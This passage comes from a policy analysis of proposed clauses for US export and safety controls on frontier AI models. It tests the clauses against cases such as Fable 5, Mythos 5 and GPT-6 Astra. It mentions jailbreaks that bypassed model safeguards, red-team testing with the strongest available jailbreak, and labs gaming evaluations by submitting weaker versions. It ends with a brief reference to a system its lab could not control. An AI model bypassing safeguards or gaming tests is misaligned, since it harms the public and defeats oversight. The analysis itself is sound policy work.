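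Clause 9 draws on the Center for American Progress, which wants judicial review of any restriction "regardless of the authority used". The Center also suggests letting Congress override restrictions, but Clause 9 leaves that out because members could vote to lift the restriction on a popular company and keep it on an unpopular one, even if both were restricted for the same reason.

Some proposals would give officials much more power than these clauses do. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress, two days before the June letter, to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Gottheimer's bill would generally make release depend on following whatever the NSA recommends. The clauses require testing before release, but apart from the short delay for weights, officials can stop a release only by showing that the model meets the trigger.

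### Results for eight cases

| Case | Likely result | What officials still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspension for 72 hours at most, then a repair | Whether other reports that week showed more than Amazon's |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Vetted customers only | Which foreign organisations qualify |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vetted customers only until safeguards improve | How hard to try to break the safeguards |
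| GPT-6 Astra | Licence to export weights; public access if its filters hold | The same |
| American open-weight model (invented) | Licence needed before publication if it meets the trigger | Which attacks belong on the list |
| Chinese open-weight model | No control, but it may become the comparison tool | Which free tools to test it with |
| Small firm's modified copy (invented) | Controlled if the changes add enough ability | What evidence justifies testing a small firm |
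| Lab that refuses testing (invented) | Vetted customers only if its public version scores close to the trigger | What counts as close |

On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not meet the trigger because Kimi K2.7, a free model, found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. But clause 2 requires examiners to use the best jailbreak they can find, and Britain's AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards in multi-step tasks within days. Nobody has published whether that bypass unlocked Mythos-level attacks. If examiners had 200 hours for each model and found a bypass that did, the public would lose access to Fable 5 until Anthropic repaired it. So the result depends partly on how many hours officials choose, and they would still have to decide on the right number even if it were the same for every lab.

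Mythos 5 is an easier case because Anthropic's partners used it, the company's strongest hacking model, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Officials could limit it to vetted customers, as Anthropic had already done. The worldwide ban on June 12 would have failed clause 6 because removing the suspect South Korean company from the customer list was a milder measure. Officials could have gone further if the whole list had been unreliable, but they would have had to state that reason.

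GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have met the trigger, given how well it built exploits and how often jailbreaks worked on it. OpenAI's separate filters might have stopped enough harmful answers to change the result, in which case the company could have launched Sol on June 26 as planned. Examiners would have tested the cheaper Terra and Luna separately, so OpenAI could have released either one if it did not meet the trigger.

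Suppose, using invented scores, that in June the best free model completes the network attack in 10% of attempts and a jailbroken GPT-5.6 in 35%. The lead is 25 points, so officials restrict GPT-5.6. By November a better free model completes the attack in 30% of attempts, which cuts the lead to 5 points, and the restriction ends at the next renewal. GPT-6 Astra is then released. With its safeguards off, it succeeds in 75% of attempts, so OpenAI needs a licence to send its weights abroad. With its filters on and the best available jailbreak, it succeeds in 40%, only 10 points above the free model, so the public can use it. If Anthropic were still limiting Mythos 5 because of the June restriction, officials would have to retest Mythos 5 against the new free model too.

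In the same month, an American lab wants to publish the weights of a model that succeeds in 55% of attempts with its safeguards off. Its lead is 25 points, so the lab needs a licence. A closed lab could sell an identical model without one if its filters kept the jailbroken score below 50%. The standard treats the two labs differently because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Open-weight developers would call this unfair, but the same reason would apply to any company that published such a model.

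Mistakenly allowing the open model's release would also affect every other lab. The model would become the comparison tool for its developer's rivals, and their leads would all shrink by 25 points. A rival model that scored 70% when jailbroken would go from 40 points ahead to 15, and officials would have to stop restricting it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would prevent this by banning any release of a covered model, including an open-source release, unless its developer takes part in government testing.

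When officials apply the clauses to a Chinese open-weight model, the result only affects how they treat American models. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Those limits might protect agencies from a model with hidden flaws, but they would not stop a foreign army from using it.

Suppose a firm with 12 employees downloads a free model and trains it on hacking data. Anthropic's framework would not cover the firm because of its size. The FRONTIER Act counts later substantial modifications together with the original training run, so it might cover the firm's version if the original model was very large, depending on how officials define "substantial". Under the clauses, the firm would face a control only if its version beat the best free model by 20 points. Officials can't examine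 every modified copy on the internet, so they would need some evidence, such as the firm's own advertising, before testing the firm's version.

The firm might not need to train anything. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, observes that better harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can give other models abilities like those of Mythos. Clause 1 therefore covers products that give a model new tools. Examiners should also test the comparison tool with the best free harness, because otherwise they would exaggerate every American lab's lead.

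A lab that refused testing would not automatically be restricted. Restricting labs for refusal alone would have covered Meta's weaker models in June for no security reason. Examiners would begin with the version anyone can use. If it scored 15 points above the free model, officials could reasonably suspect that a full test would find another 5 points. If it scored only 2 points above, they would have little reason to act. The clauses do not settle the cases in between, so officials would have to publish a cutoff before the first refusal.

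### Too slow and too easy to game

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Events in Congress give this some support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that Rep. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author. President Trump has objected to anything that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

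The objection is strong against putting details such as test scores into a statute but weaker against the clauses, because Congress or BIS would fix only the procedure, and examiners could change the attacks and the comparison tool as models improved. Officials could still stop a model within hours.

A more serious problem is that some of what the standard needs does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal for assuming that evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors are ready, when they will take years to build. It warns that Congress could cancel state laws before the federal replacement works. The clauses need less than that proposal does, since CAISI already tests models and Anthropic repeated Amazon's tasks on eight other models in under three weeks. But examiners would still have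 to agree on a list of attacks and a fair way to run each one. Until then, officials could follow clauses 5, 7 and 8, which need no new tests.

Labs would try to game a fixed trigger. Examiners could keep the test questions secret and retest the version that customers get. The bills are weak on this point. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, found that the FRONTIER Act as introduced gave officials no power to demand documents or testimony from a lab after an incident. Without that power, examiners might never learn that a lab had submitted a weaker version for testing.

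Leaving the trigger unpublished also invites gaming. The R Street Institute argues that rules that appear arbitrary encourage companies to game them and comply selectively. When nobody knows what triggers the controls, a lab does better by cultivating officials than by improving its filters. Publishing the trigger shifts at least some of that effort to safeguards.

### Costs for the leading lab and for American sales

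The leading lab will usually be furthest ahead of free tools, so a neutral rule will restrict it most often. If it has four months to earn back its training costs before rivals catch up, limiting access to vetted customers for 45 days uses up about 38% of that time. The full 60 days that Gottheimer's bill allows for review would use up half, although labs could run some of their own safety tests during the review.

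Part of this cost is unavoidable, because the added risk comes from the leader's model. But a leader whose safeguards hold can keep selling, which gives it a reason to spend more on them.

The clauses might also give the leading labs an advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that heavy-handed rules can entrench established companies. A large lab can keep staff in Washington to answer examiners' questions, while a start-up with 30 engineers might lose its best people to this work for a month. The government could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests and doing most of the work itself.

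Graylin and Rosenwasser's main objection is that controls push buyers towards foreign models. They note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. However, Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before June 12, so the letter can have affected how Z.ai marketed the model but hardly its decision to build it. The OpenRouter figures compare late 2024 with 2026, so they can't show how much of the change came from one 18-day control.

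The objection has better historical support. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American rules on products including night vision equipment and communications satellites have led buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to develop their own. He also thinks controlling too little lets dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly right answer.

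Clause 4 avoids the worst version of this problem, in which the US restricts an ability that buyers can get from a Chinese model the same day. It counts foreign subscription services as well as downloads, since American officials can't withdraw those either. But a German hospital could still fear losing its American model overnight. A published trigger and a 72-hour limit make that less likely, yet any hospital that can't go three days without the model would still want a second supplier.

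### Export law or domestic safety law

Critics of the June letter often say that officials used the wrong law, because a misused model is dangerous whoever uses it. The R Street Institute adds that the letter would not have stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They note that China requires a security assessment before any public launch and that more than 700 models had completed one by the end of 2025. They acknowledge that the assessment includes content controls, which would make it a poor template for an American law.

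This objection is right about remote access. A domestic law could stop American criminals as well as foreign spies, and labs would not have to check citizenship. It could also deal with models that cause harm by themselves, although the bills would need work. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face began during such testing.

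Export law is still the natural tool for weights, since no domestic regulator can recover a copy sent to a foreign military. The clauses would work under export or domestic law with little change except to who loses access. Congress could put them in a domestic statute for remote access and have BIS apply the same tests to exports of weights.

### No control at all, or more discretion

Some critics would reject even a fair version of this control. The R Street Institute treats vulnerabilities in AI models as ordinary software flaws that need patches, and it warns that any president could use the June precedent against an inconvenient lab. Schneier expects other leading models to be no more than a few months behind and open ones less than a year behind, so a ban can only delay the problem.

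A delay can still be valuable. If a model can break into hospital networks that no free tool can, a six-month delay gives hospitals time to repair their software, provided that defenders have the model in the meantime. If nobody uses the time, Schneier is right and the developer has lost sales for nothing. Officials should therefore have to show at each renewal what defenders have done with the time. As for the precedent, if officials refuse to write a standard, Lutnick and his successors would still have the power he used and would be free to use it without one.

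Others would give officials more freedom than the clauses allow. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June letter even though no other department had formally reviewed it. The best argument for this view is that intelligence can be urgent and incomplete. An agency might learn that a foreign unit is using a model without knowing how, and no hacking test would confirm it. Under the clauses, officials could suspend the model for 72 hours, and Anthropic's 30 days of stored records would help them find the accounts. They could not block all public access for weeks unless the model met the trigger.

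Officials might reasonably want an exception for such cases. It should cover only the users they suspect, because evidence about one foreign unit does not show that other customers are dangerous. BIS can already restrict a particular buyer it knows about. To suspend everyone for longer, officials would have to persuade the judge in clause 9 that narrower measures had failed.

A third group wants far stronger limits than export officials have proposed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its supporters could fairly say that the nine clauses deal only with people who misuse a model, and that a lab could satisfy all of them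 while building a system it could not control.
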